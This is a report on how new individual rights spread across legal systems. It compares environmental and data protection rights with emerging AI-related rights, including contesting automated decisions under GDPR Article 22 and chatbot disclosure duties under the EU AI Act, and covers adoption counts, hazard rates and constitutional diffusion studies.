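# How new individual rights spread across legal systems and what that predicts for AI rights

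## What counts as a new right, and how law spreads between countries

Rights diffuse when one jurisdiction's adoption of a legal right makes adoption by another more likely. Adoption here means writing the right into a constitution, a statute or a binding ruling, whether or not anyone obeys it. Fifty years ago hardly any constitution contained a right to a healthy environment, and only a handful of countries gave people statutory rights over their personal data. Most of the world's legal systems now have both. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have studied how that happened, and their work bears on a newer group of rights still at an early stage.

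In this report, AI rights are legal entitlements that a person holds against those who build or use AI systems. The phrase sometimes refers to rights for the AI systems themselves, which is a different subject. Two AI rights are well enough established in law to compare. The right to contest lets a person challenge an automated decision and, usually, have a human review it. A machine-disclosure rule is a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

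Suppose a woman applies online for a loan, the lender's software rejects her, and a chatbot with a human first name answers when she writes to ask why. Her rights depend on where she lives. In Germany, she can generally require a person at the lender to review her case, and the company behind the chatbot had to design it so that she would know she was talking to a machine. In Brazil, she can request a review of the refusal. In the United States, federal credit law entitles her to the reasons for the refusal, but no general federal statute entitles her to a human reviewer.

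### The right to contest an automated decision

The best-known version of this right is in Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the European Union's main law on personal data. The article first gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It then lists exceptions, followed by safeguards. One of the safeguards is the right to contest the decision, so a person can use that right only if several conditions hold.

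A German loan case clarified those conditions. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay by grouping people who share characteristics and assuming they will behave alike. When OQ asked for the data behind her score, the agency told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court, and the German judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

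The Court named three conditions that must all hold. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to cover the calculation of a credit score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score did. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Here the Court relied on the German judges' finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

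"Solely" is probably the word that matters most in practice, because a bank whose clerk signs each refusal can argue that a human took the decision. If the Court had looked only at the bank's step, the agency would have owed OQ no information because it had decided nothing, and the bank could have given her none because it generally does not have it. The Court avoided this by treating the score itself as the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It is less clear how strong that reliance must be, and a lender whose staff override the score in one case out of five could still argue that it does not draw strongly on it.

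Where all three conditions hold, the automated decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, face tighter limits. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least offer human intervention and let the person express a view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises the automation must itself contain safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include at least the same entitlements.

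Human intervention and contestation are distinct, though easily confused. A reviewer who reopens the file, sees the same score and confirms the refusal has intervened, but Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest cannot be reduced to such a review or to a general objection to the outcome. Bayamlioğlu (2022), in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, treats contestation as the core remedy of Article 22 and derives transparency requirements from it, since people cannot argue against a decision they know nothing about.

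The CJEU ruled similarly in a later case, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The person affected must be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision and how, according to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Telling them how much a change in the data would have changed the result may help, but handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. A company that claims that the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

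The EU's AI Act, a separate law that entered into force in 2024, adds another right to an explanation. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The explanation must come from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which in the loan case is the lender. Article 86 is broader than Article 22 in that it covers any decision the deployer makes on the basis of the system's output, even if a clerk signs off on it. It is otherwise narrower. The system must be one of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page notes. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.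 The article also applies only where no other EU law already provides the explanation, so it matters only when the GDPR gives no such right, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out. Article 86 does not give the person the power to have the decision changed.

It is also uncertain when Article 86 begins to have effect. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the parts that the EU postponed that summer. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page. Because the right applies to high-risk systems, it may cover little before then. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, the legislators said that late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome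 than they had expected.

For loans, the law has moved the other way. Under a new EU directive on consumer credit, borrowers have a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, in the words of the European Parliament's summary. This is a much lower bar than "solely". The right includes an explanation, a chance to state one's view and a review of the credit decision, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a blog on financial regulation. Article 22 has been less secure. The European Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of a package to simplify digital law, but a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by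 a network of digital rights groups.

### The duty to disclose a machine

The EU's machine-disclosure rule, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, applies to the provider of an AI system, meaning the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the first interaction begins. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in the circumstances. It also does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. Other paragraphs of Article 50 cover deepfakes and the labelling of synthetic content.

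The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* breaks the duty into four criteria. The product must be an AI system, it must be designed for a genuine two-way exchange, it must communicate directly and not through a human intermediary, and the other party must be a natural person. In the loan example, the rule covers the chatbot but not the software that refused the application, because that software worked in the background. If an employee had pasted the chatbot's drafts into emails sent under the employee's own name, the rule would presumably not apply, although the applicant would have read much the same words. The Commission wants a narrow reading of the exception for obvious cases, and that exception would be unlikely to cover a chatbot with a human first name.

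### Rights and regulatory duties

The GDPR allowed OQ to start proceedings herself. She made her demand to SCHUFA, complained to the regulator when it refused, and then took the regulator to court. Article 50 gives the loan applicant no comparable path if she finds out that her correspondent was software. The provider owes the duty, and national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. She can report the company, and consumer law may help her, but Article 50 itself gives her no right to claim a correction or money.

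A machine-disclosure rule is an AI right in the strict sense only where the person it protects can enforce it. Elsewhere it is a regulatory duty, and how much people benefit from it depends on the regulator's budget and priorities. A count of countries with "AI transparency" laws includes both kinds of rule.

It is not always clear whether a rule is a right or a prohibition. Legislators drafted Article 22 of the GDPR as a right, but the CJEU held in OQ's case that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Shortly before the ruling, Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) had argued in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that the choice between these readings has far-reaching consequences. If Article 22 were only a right, a lender could automate refusals until a customer objected. Under the court's reading, the lender needs one of the exceptions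 from the start, and a regulator can step in without waiting for a complaint.

### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Scholars usually group the ways one country's law can affect another's into four mechanisms. Goderis and Versteeg (2014), in *The diffusion of constitutional rights*, call them coercion, competition, learning and acculturation, though many others call the last one emulation.

Coercion is outside pressure to adopt a law. Rules on automated decisions spread this way within Europe. France prohibited certain fully automated decisions in 1978, but few other countries had a similar rule until a 1995 EU directive required one. Every member state then adopted it, as Djeffal (2020) recounts in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. "Coercion" is a strong word for an obligation the governments had agreed among themselves. It fits better for the states that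 joined the EU later and had to accept its existing law as a condition of entry.

Law can spread through competition between countries for trade or investment. The EU's adequacy decisions can create this kind of competition. In these decisions, the European Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Suppose two neighbouring countries sell call-centre services to European firms, but only one has an adequacy decision. Companies in the other must arrange legal safeguards for their data transfers and may lose customers because of the added cost. Their government then has a commercial reason to pass a stronger data protection law, even if the EU hasn't asked for one.

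Learning means drawing on the results of others. Djeffal reports that French legislators in the 1970s looked at "crime coefficients" in the United States and reacted against them, fearing that decisions would lose their "humane character". Strictly speaking, this was learning without diffusion, because the French learned about an American practice but had no American rule to copy. An example of both would be a parliament that waited to see whether Article 22 made European loans slower or more expensive, found that it had not, and copied it for that reason.

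Emulation is copying what is seen as proper. Constitutions are the standard examples, because the drafters of a new state's first constitution have a whole document to fill and respected models at hand. Goderis and Versteeg recorded which of 108 rights appeared in each constitution since the Second World War. They found that a country's adoption of a right correlates with earlier adoption by its former coloniser and by countries with the same legal origin or religion, and that these correlations are strongest for a first constitution. This looks like emulation, but pressure from aid donors may also play a part, because adoption also correlates with earlier adoption by countries that share a donor.

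Trade, courts and model laws are routes by which law spreads, and each can involve several mechanisms. When the EU ties free data flows to the content of a foreign statute, the foreign government may feel both pressure from Brussels and rivalry with its neighbours. Trade can also spread a rule through companies. A chatbot provider that must disclose in Europe may find it cheaper to disclose everywhere. A foreign legislature may then write the practice into law after seeing that it does no harm, which is mostly a case of learning. Scholars call both steps the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when companies change their conduct and de jure when a foreign country changes its statute.

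How a court ruling spreads depends on whether other courts are bound by it. A CJEU interpretation binds the national courts of every member state that face the same issue, so the judgment in OQ's case changed the working law of 27 countries without a vote in any parliament. A judge in Nairobi or Bogotá can cite the judgment but doesn't have to follow it. Either its reasoning or the Court's standing may have persuaded a judge who does cite it, and readers of that judge's ruling can rarely tell which.

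A model law is a template that an international body, campaign group or industry writes for legislatures to copy. Legislators may adopt one because it has worked elsewhere, because respected states have it, or sometimes because a lender expects it. Treaties can also serve as templates. Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, had no rule on automated decisions in 1981, but its modernised 2018 text has one, and a country can copy that rule without ratifying the treaty.

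Forecasters need to distinguish between these mechanisms because different events affect each one. Pressure to adopt a law may lapse when a trade relationship deteriorates, and a law that other countries are learning from can turn out badly in the country that adopted it.

### Why similar laws do not prove diffusion

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs across several hundred societies. Francis Galton objected that Tylor had treated the societies as independent cases when some might have copied their customs from a common source. Researchers who study how laws spread have the reverse problem, because countries with similar laws may have responded separately to a common shock instead of copying each other. Max Weber gave the example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain.

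Diffusion from country A to country B requires that

Pr(B adopts | A has adopted, S) > Pr(B adopts | A has not adopted, S),

where S stands for the conditions that both countries face. Raw counts of laws show only the inequality without S, and that one can hold when neither country pays the other any attention. Suppose that no country has a machine-disclosure rule before chatbots become common, and that afterwards each has an even chance of having one, independently of the rest. A researcher samples pairs of countries, half of them from before the change and half from after. Where A has a rule, B has one half the time. Where A has none, B has one only a sixth of the time, because most of those pairs date from before chatbots. Adoption by A appears to triple the chance of adoption by B, although there is no influence at all.

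The example is realistic, since capable chatbots reached most countries within a few months of one another. Legislatures that wrote similar disclosure rules soon afterwards may have read each other's bills or just heard the same complaints from voters.

Rules on automated decisions provide clearer evidence. Countries across the rich world faced the same shock when computers entered public administration in the 1960s and 1970s, but their legal responses differed. The early data protection laws of Hesse and of West Germany did not address automated decisions. France legislated on them after a scandal over SAFARI, a plan to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identifier. If computers alone had driven adoption, more countries would have had such a rule by 1990. Every EU member state acquired one after the 1995 directive, which is hard to explain without the directive.

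Influence is harder to establish in most cases. Goderis and Versteeg use a spatial lag model, a regression in which a country's choice depends on the earlier choices of countries linked to it. The time order helps show the direction of influence, because later adopters cannot have influenced earlier ones. But countries with the same legal origin or former coloniser are also alike in other ways, and may face the same problems a few years apart, so they could adopt the same law independently. Copied wording, or a minister's statement that a foreign government had asked for the law, is often better evidence of influence than the correlation.

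### Why environmental and data protection rights are the comparison

Forecasters need examples of rights that emerged recently and have since spread widely, so that the record covers both the slow early years and the later ones. The right to a healthy environment and rights over personal data both qualify. The first spread largely through constitutions and the second through statutes.

The environmental right resembles AI rights in that the people who hold them depend on information the other side controls. Someone who lives downstream of a factory usually cannot measure what is in the water, just as a loan applicant cannot inspect a scoring model. But a constitutional right to clean air and water protects goods that whole communities share and is mainly a claim on the state, while the right to contest protects one person's interest in one decision, often against a private company.

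Data protection is a much closer comparison. The right to contest developed within it, and a country that copies the whole GDPR gets a version of Article 22. But data protection spread with the help of an incentive that the AI Act lacks. A foreign government that passes a good enough privacy law can win an adequacy decision for all its companies at once. By contrast, a provider outside the EU must comply with the machine-disclosure rule in Article 50 of the AI Act if people in the EU use its chatbot, regardless of the law in its home country, and its government gains no extra access to the European market by adopting the same rule.

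## Counts of adoption since the 1970s

Environmental rights and data protection rights both first entered law in 1970, each in a state within a federation. Illinois adopted a constitution that gave each person "the right to a healthful environment", and the German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law. Countries began adopting both kinds of rights within a few years, and researchers have since counted how many did.

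### Constitutions with an environmental right

Portugal's constitution of 1976 usually counts as the first national one with a right to a healthy environment, and Spain's followed in 1978. Yugoslavia gave its citizens a "right and duty" to look after the environment in 1974, but that country no longer exists, so Portugal's provision is the oldest still in force. *The Case for Environmental Human Rights*, a 2021 law review article, reports that about 50 constitutions expressly contained the right in the mid-1990s, around 60 by 2004, 65 by 2009, 76 by 2014 and 84 by mid-2021. The last figure is a little under half of the United Nations' 193 members.

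Other researchers reached much higher figures for roughly the same years. David Boyd, a Canadian lawyer who later became the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, found 92 constitutions in the early 2010s. The method used in *Constitutional Environmental Human Rights* (Jeffords, 2011) helps explain why the counts differ. For his 2010 count, Jeffords searched 198 national constitutions for words such as "environment", "resource" and "water", and found that 142 referred to the environment at least once. He then removed 17 in which the reference created no entitlement. Equatorial Guinea's constitution, for example, only reserved the supply of water and electricity to the public sector. That left 125 with an environmental human right "or at least the makings of one".

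A provision with the makings of a right may be only a policy statement. Lawyers distinguish enforceable law, which gives people a claim they can take to court, from directive principles, which are goals for a government to pursue. Albania's 1998 constitution puts the environment among social objectives that the state pursues within "the means at its disposal". Jeffords still counts Albania among his 125, though he found qualifications of this kind in 19 constitutions. Some weaken the right directly, and others leave the whole matter to ordinary legislation. His method can also miss a right. He left out France because the article he found only mentions an Economic, Social and Environmental Council, but France's separate environmental charter, which has had constitutional force since 2005, contains the right.

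The UN Environment Programme's *The Right to a Healthy Environment in Practice* (2025) has the broadest recent tally. It counts 165 countries that recognise the right, 12 of which did so in the preceding decade. A country qualifies through its constitution, its legislation or a treaty it has ratified. The treaty criterion is generous, because the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights grants a satisfactory environment to "all peoples", and it is not obvious that an individual can claim this right.

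Court rulings are even harder to count. A 2020 UN report listed 18 countries in which the right was implied by some other right, such as the right to life. *The Case for Environmental Human Rights* could confirm only six of them. The list included Ireland, although its Supreme Court had rejected the claim, and Liberia, seemingly only because it is a party to the African Charter.

The UN General Assembly recognised the right in 2022, a year after the Human Rights Council. The vote was 161 to none with 8 abstentions, according to Puentes Riaño (2024), in *Overview of the implementation of the human right...* The resolution was not binding, so it added no country to any of these counts. If 84 constitutions had an express right in mid-2021, at least 77 of the governments that voted in favour represented countries without one, which suggests that voting for a right at the UN is much easier than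 writing it into a constitution.

### Countries with a data protection law

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had such laws, according to *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025) by Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar who has tracked them for many years. An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted one since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

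Adoption has slowed since the 2010s, although the second average makes it look as if it is still speeding up. In *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, Greenleaf and Cottier counted 10 new countries in the 1970s, 10 in the 1980s, 20 in the 1990s, 40 in the 2000s and 62 in the 2010s. They expected more than 200 countries to have a law by the end of the 2020s if the trend continued. At 5.4 a year from March 2025, the total would be just under 200. Greenleaf (2025) had added Gambia and Djibouti in social media posts by November of that year, bringing the total to 174.

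The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, has a much lower figure. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, counted only comprehensive national laws in effect. That excludes the United States, which regulates privacy sector by sector and state by state. Greenleaf includes the United States from 1974, when Congress passed the Privacy Act, which covers federal agencies. He also accepts laws that apply only to companies, as in Singapore, and treats self-governing territories such as Jersey and Hong Kong as separate countries. He counts laws that are not yet in force, such as one the Seychelles passed in 2003 that had still not taken effect in January 2015.

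Swift (2023) reported in *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* that UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted 137 countries with data protection laws in 2023, while Greenleaf counted 162. Greenleaf's rule suits a study of adoption because it records when a legislature passes a law. It is less useful to someone like the rejected loan applicant, who gains nothing from a law that applies only to government departments.

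His series also counts each country only once, when it passes its first law. Greenleaf concluded for the first time in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws in new countries. Benin, for example, entered the count in 2009 and replaced its law in 2017 with one closely modelled on the GDPR. The new law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. This brought Benin much closer to a right to contest such decisions, but the worldwide total stayed the same.

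### Hazard rates

The number of new laws in a year is hard to interpret without knowing how many jurisdictions were left to pass one. The hazard rate takes this into account. For year t it is

h(t) = n(t) / (N − A(t−1)),

where n(t) is the number of jurisdictions that pass their first law that year, A(t−1) is the number that had one by the end of the previous year, and N is the number of jurisdictions in the world. Greenleaf (2015), in *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills (4rd Ed, January 2015)*, gives the year of the first law for each of 109 jurisdictions. For N, his 2019 survey in Privacy Laws & Business (2019) uses 231, which includes territories with their own internet domain.

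Six jurisdictions passed a first law in 1992, six in 2008 and six in 2012. At the start of 1992, 23 jurisdictions already had a law and 208 did not, so the hazard, meaning the share of jurisdictions without a law that passed one that year, was 6/208, or 2.9%. The number without a law had fallen to 159 by the start of 2008 and to 134 by 2012, so the same six new laws gave hazards of 3.8% and 4.5%. A jurisdiction without a law was about one and a half times as likely to pass one in 2012 as in 1992.

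The table below shows the same calculation over longer periods. The first three rows come from the 2015 table. The last two use the totals and averages from Greenleaf's later work and the average size of the pool over the period, so they are approximate.

| Period | New laws a year | Jurisdictions without a law at the start | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 1.2 | 222 | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 2.1 | 210 | 1.0% |
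| 2000s | 3.8 | 189 | 2.2% |
| 2010s | 6.2 | 151 | about 5% |
| 2020 to March 2025 | 5.4 | 89 | about 7% |

The last two rows show that fewer countries a year adopted a law after 2020 than in the 2010s. The hazard, which is the yearly rate of adoption among countries still without a law, rose anyway because the number of those countries had fallen by a larger proportion.

Using 231 jurisdictions throughout makes the early rates slightly too low, because Slovenia, Ukraine and other present-day countries were not yet independent in 1980. With 200 jurisdictions, the rate for the 1980s would be 0.6%.

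The hazard rose even though the keenest adopters generally go first, which should lower it over time by leaving a more reluctant group behind. Something must have more than offset this effect. It could have been the example of earlier adopters or a change that affected all countries, and statistical studies of why countries adopt rights try to distinguish between the two.

The number of new laws each year can't stay steady indefinitely, because the hazard (the share of jurisdictions without a law that adopt one in a given year) would eventually have to reach 100%. In June 2025 Greenleaf estimated that at 5.2 new countries a year the laws could be universal in eight years, although he expected a few holdouts, perhaps including North Korea. If the hazard stayed at 7% instead, 33 of the 59 jurisdictions that had no law in March 2025 would still have none eight years later. It isn't clear which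 assumption is better. In 2023 Greenleaf had found 36 UN members with neither a law nor a bill, including nine Pacific Island states. He saw nothing that united the 36, and "certainly not some principled opposition", as Swift quotes him. Small states with other priorities might adopt a law quickly once a neighbour or donor offers a draft, or they might not adopt one for decades.

### Testing a naive forecast

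At the end of 2011, the simplest way to forecast how many jurisdictions would have a data protection law in March 2025 was to extend the average pace so far. According to the 2015 table, 97 jurisdictions had passed a law in the 39 years from 1973 to 2011, or about 2.5 a year. Another 13.2 years at that pace would add 33, for a forecast of 130. The actual figure was 172, so the forecast would have missed more than half of the 75 new laws.

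The 2015 table is a fairer starting point than the count available at the time, from Greenleaf's first survey in 2011, which listed only 76 countries. The same method predicts about 102 from that figure. But the 2015 table shows 88 jurisdictions with a law by the end of 2010, so the 2011 survey missed or excluded at least 12. Starting from the 2011 count would unfairly blame the method for the part of the error that comes from bad data.

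Even the corrected baseline may be slightly low. The 2019 survey in Privacy Laws & Business puts the total for about 2014 at 115, whereas the 2015 table has 108 at the end of that year. Some of the 75 laws counted as new may therefore be older ones that Greenleaf identified later. If seven of them date from before 2012, the forecast rises to about 139, which is still far too low.

The slow early decades pull down the long-run average. A forecast based only on the five years from 2007 to 2011, when 5.6 jurisdictions a year passed a law, would have been almost exactly right at 171. The same method was less accurate at earlier dates. At the end of 2001 it would have predicted 75 jurisdictions ten years later, and there were 97. At the end of 1991 it would have predicted 39, and there were 49. The method worked in 2011 because the yearly number of new laws was about to level off, which nobody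 could have known from the table at the time.

Between 2007 and 2011, about 3.6% of the jurisdictions that had not yet adopted did so each year. Extending that rate gives 149 jurisdictions by March 2025, which is closer to the actual count than a forecast from the long-run average but still 23 short, because the rate kept rising.

Straight-line projections are least accurate for a young right. At the end of 1985, after 13 years of national legislation, 13 jurisdictions had a data protection law. Extending that rate of one a year to March 2025 gives 52, less than a third of the actual number. Machine-disclosure rules have an even shorter record, so a straight line through their first few years would be weak evidence of how widely they will be adopted by 2040. Data protection's later acceleration would be equally weak evidence that they will accelerate too, since this comparison includes data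 protection only because it spread widely.

### Constitutions and statutes

The two rights have spread in different patterns over time. In the table below, the environmental figures are counts of express constitutional rights, taken from *The Case for Environmental Human Rights*. The data protection figures are Greenleaf's and are for the end of each year, except the 2021 figure, which is from early in the year.

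| Year | Constitutions with an express environmental right | Jurisdictions with a data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | about 50 | 34 |
| 2004 | about 60 | 65 |
| 2009 | 65 | 80 |
| 2014 | 76 | 108 |
| 2021 | 84 | 145 |

The environmental right was well ahead of data protection in the 1990s and then fell behind. From the mid-1990s to 2021, about 1.3 constitutions a year added it, or roughly 1% of the UN members that still lacked it. Overall, this rate barely changed during the period, although it was higher between 2009 and 2014. The equivalent rate for data protection was above 2% in the 2000s and around 5% in the 2010s.

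Much of the difference probably comes from the type of law. A parliament can pass a statute in any session, but a country can add a constitutional right only by writing a new constitution or amending the old one, and amendment often requires a supermajority or a referendum. The ages of constitutions fit this explanation. Jeffords found that in developing countries, constitutions that mentioned the environment were on average 21 years old in 2010, compared with 37 years for those that did not. In developed countries the averages were 48 and 92. He measured the age of the constitution, not the clause, so an old constitution with a recent amendment counts as old, which makes the contrast look weaker than it is.

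Many countries wrote new constitutions after the end of the Cold War, which may be why the environmental right had such an early lead. Fewer governments were drafting constitutions in later years. Anyone forecasting from the early 1990s would have mistaken a burst of constitution-writing for growing demand for the right.

Machine-disclosure rules and the right to contest are mostly statutory, so data protection is the better guide to how fast they could spread. Legislatures can also reverse statutes more easily than constitutional rights. The European Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR required no constitutional amendment, and a series that records only each country's first law would not show the change.

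### What the counts leave out

None of these figures shows what caused adoption. Adoption could start slowly, become more likely among the remaining countries and then level off because countries copied one another, or because they responded separately to a common shock that reached some later than others.

The counts also give every law the same weight. Thailand has been in Greenleaf's table since 1997 because of an Official Information Act that covered only the public sector. It counts as much as France, whose 1978 law already restricted automated decisions.

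Greenleaf warned in Privacy Laws & Business that a place on his list does not show "whether the laws are effectively enforced". He gave China as the prime example of a country where state surveillance may largely cancel out the benefits of the law. More recently, in *The global trajectory of 50 years of data privacy laws*, he described an impasse by 2026 between these laws and surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting and exploiting personal data. Studies of whether adopted rights change practice have to use other evidence, but the 2015 table does contain one warning sign, since 16 of its 109 jurisdictions had no specialised data protection authority. In five of those, including South Africa and the Philippines, the law provided for an authority that the government had not yet set up.

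## Statistical studies of why countries adopt rights

Countries adopted data protection laws at a rising yearly rate for decades, but counts can't show whether they were copying one another. Researchers test for copying by checking whether particular countries follow particular others. If former French colonies tended to adopt a right after France did, and former British colonies after Britain did, a change that affected the whole world at once would not explain the pattern well. Constitutions suit this method because researchers can compare dozens of rights across nearly every country over several decades.

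### The spatial lag model

*Words of Liberty* (2010), Versteeg's doctoral thesis at Oxford, details the kind of model that she and Goderis later published. She coded the constitutions of 188 countries from 1946 to 2006 for 108 rights, from free expression to a right to sports. Each observation is one right in one country in one year, included only if the country's constitution lacked that right the year before. Countries adopted the right in 7,475 of the 505,348 observations, so the average chance of adoption was about 1.5% a year. This is a hazard rate like the ones for data protection laws, but it covers all 108 rights.

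In symbols, the model is

A(c,i,t) = Σₖ ρₖ Lₖ(c,i,t) + α(i,t) + γ(c,t) + ε(c,i,t),

where Lₖ(c,i,t) = Σⱼ wₖ(i,j,t−1) R(c,j,t−1), summed over all countries j other than i.

On the left, A is 1 if country i adds right c to its constitution in year t and 0 if it still lacks the right. On the right, R is 1 if country j had the right a year earlier. The weight wₖ measures how closely i and j are linked in one respect, such as trade or religion, and each country's weights add to one. The spatial lag Lₖ is the share of a country's partners that already have the right, with closer partners counting more. If a country shares a legal origin with 20 others and five of them have a right to health, its legal-origin lag for that right is 0.25.

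The coefficient ρₖ is the rise in the yearly chance of adoption when the lag goes from 0 (no partner has the right) to 1 (all of them do). Versteeg estimated a dozen of these coefficients together, so the estimate for shared religion is adjusted for shared language and a shared border.

The terms α and γ control for rival explanations. α is a separate constant for each country in each year, and it absorbs whatever makes a country readier to adopt rights in general, such as a revolution. γ is a constant for each right in each year, and it absorbs whatever makes one right more popular everywhere, such as a new UN treaty on children. ε is the part of adoption that the model leaves unexplained. The model therefore tests whether a country that changes its constitution favours the rights its partners have over other rights, and by more than the rest of the world does at the time.

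### Which countries follow which

The table below gives Versteeg's estimates in percentage points a year. "None" marks an estimate she could not distinguish from zero, and "weak" marks one significant only at the 10% level.

| Link between the countries | All years | Years of a first constitution | 1989–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same legal origin | 2.6 | 38.2 | 3.1 |
| Same main aid donor | 2.2 | 18.4 | none |
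| Same former coloniser | 2.0 | none | none |
| Same main religion | 1.7 | 12.4 (weak) | 2.8 |
| Countries it exports to | 0.8 (weak) | 13.8 | none |
| The former coloniser itself | 0.7 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Same official language | none | 18.7 | −2.8 |
| Shared border | none | none | 2.2 |
| The aid donor itself | none | none | none |
| Military allies | −1.0 | none | −1.8 |

Legal origin, meaning whether a country's law descends from the English, French, German, Scandinavian or socialist tradition, has the largest effect over the whole period. Versteeg split the data into three periods, and legal origin and religion are the only links with a clear positive effect in each. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the 0.7 points for the former coloniser are the effect of one country's decision, while the 2.6 points for legal origin are the effect if every country in the legal family has the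 right.

These effects look small because they are yearly. A country with a 1.5% chance of adopting a right each year has a 26% chance of adopting it within 20 years. If another half of its legal family adopts the right, the yearly chance rises by 1.3 points to 2.8%, and the 20-year chance rises to 43%. Adoption by the former coloniser alone raises the 20-year chance from 26% to 36%.

The much larger figures for first constitutions make sense, since drafters have to choose a whole list of rights at once. In all other years, the effect of legal origin falls to 1.2 points. An abstract of *Transnational Constitutions*, another version of the research, attributes 46% of the variation in first bills of rights to transnational influence, using data on 180 countries from 1948 to 2001. Copying seems to happen mostly when a country has a reason to write a long document quickly.

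Rich countries copied less. Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, a shared legal origin was the only link with a clear effect, at 2.1 points. Countries outside the OECD also followed those with the same religion, coloniser or main donor, as well as the countries they exported to and those they competed with for export markets.

Versteeg tested whether countries follow the world as a whole, as some sociologists have proposed, and found no sign of it in any period. Countries followed other recipients of the same donor's aid, but did not copy the donor's own constitution. The effect among recipients was strongest before 1974, at 6 points, and had gone by the 1990s. The negative figure for military allies is surprising. Before presenting any results, Versteeg suggests that allies may avoid each other's models because alliances often link old enemies.

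*The Transnational Origins of Constitutions*, a conference version by Goderis and Versteeg that covers 192 countries, reports much the same pattern involving legal origin, religion, colonial ties and aid. This shows that the result doesn't depend on whether a few countries are included in the sample. But all the versions use the same coding of constitutions, so this isn't an independent replication.

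The model is less informative about which mechanism was at work. Versteeg treats a shared aid donor as a sign of coercion in her hypotheses but as a measure of competition in her variables. Recipients may adopt a right because the donor insists on it or because they want to look better than other recipients. She also concedes that learning and emulation would look the same in the data when they follow ties of language or religion.

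### Whether treaties change constitutions

Countries can also take rights from a shared international text. *Getting to Rights* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons, 2013) examines two such texts. One is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a non-binding list that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. The other is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds the states that ratify it.

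One study of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights counted how many of 350 constitutions written after 1948 included each of 74 rights, 35 of which are in the Declaration. A right in the Declaration appeared about one and a half times as often as a right outside it that was equally old and had been equally common in 1948. In one striking case, no constitution in force in 1948 had a right to the free development of one's personality, but 22% of those written since then do.

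The Declaration may have reflected the ideas of its time more than it shaped them. In a draft paper, *Imagining a world without the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2017) re-examined the question with data on 116 rights. They used a change-point analysis, which finds the year when a series moves to a new level. In 1943, five years before the Declaration was adopted, constitutions became markedly more similar to it, and the average number of rights they contained jumped.

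Better evidence that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights influenced constitutions comes from an accident in its drafting. In 1945, 75% of constitutions gave people a right to petition the authorities, and most of the drafters apparently meant to include it. They left it out after failing to settle whether individuals should also be able to petition the UN, and it then became less common in new constitutions. The right to life, a less expected choice, was included and spread from 27% of constitutions in 1945 to 77%. The ideas popular at the time can't easily explain why a common right declined after being left out by mistake, although this is only one right, and petitions may have gone out of fashion for other reasons.

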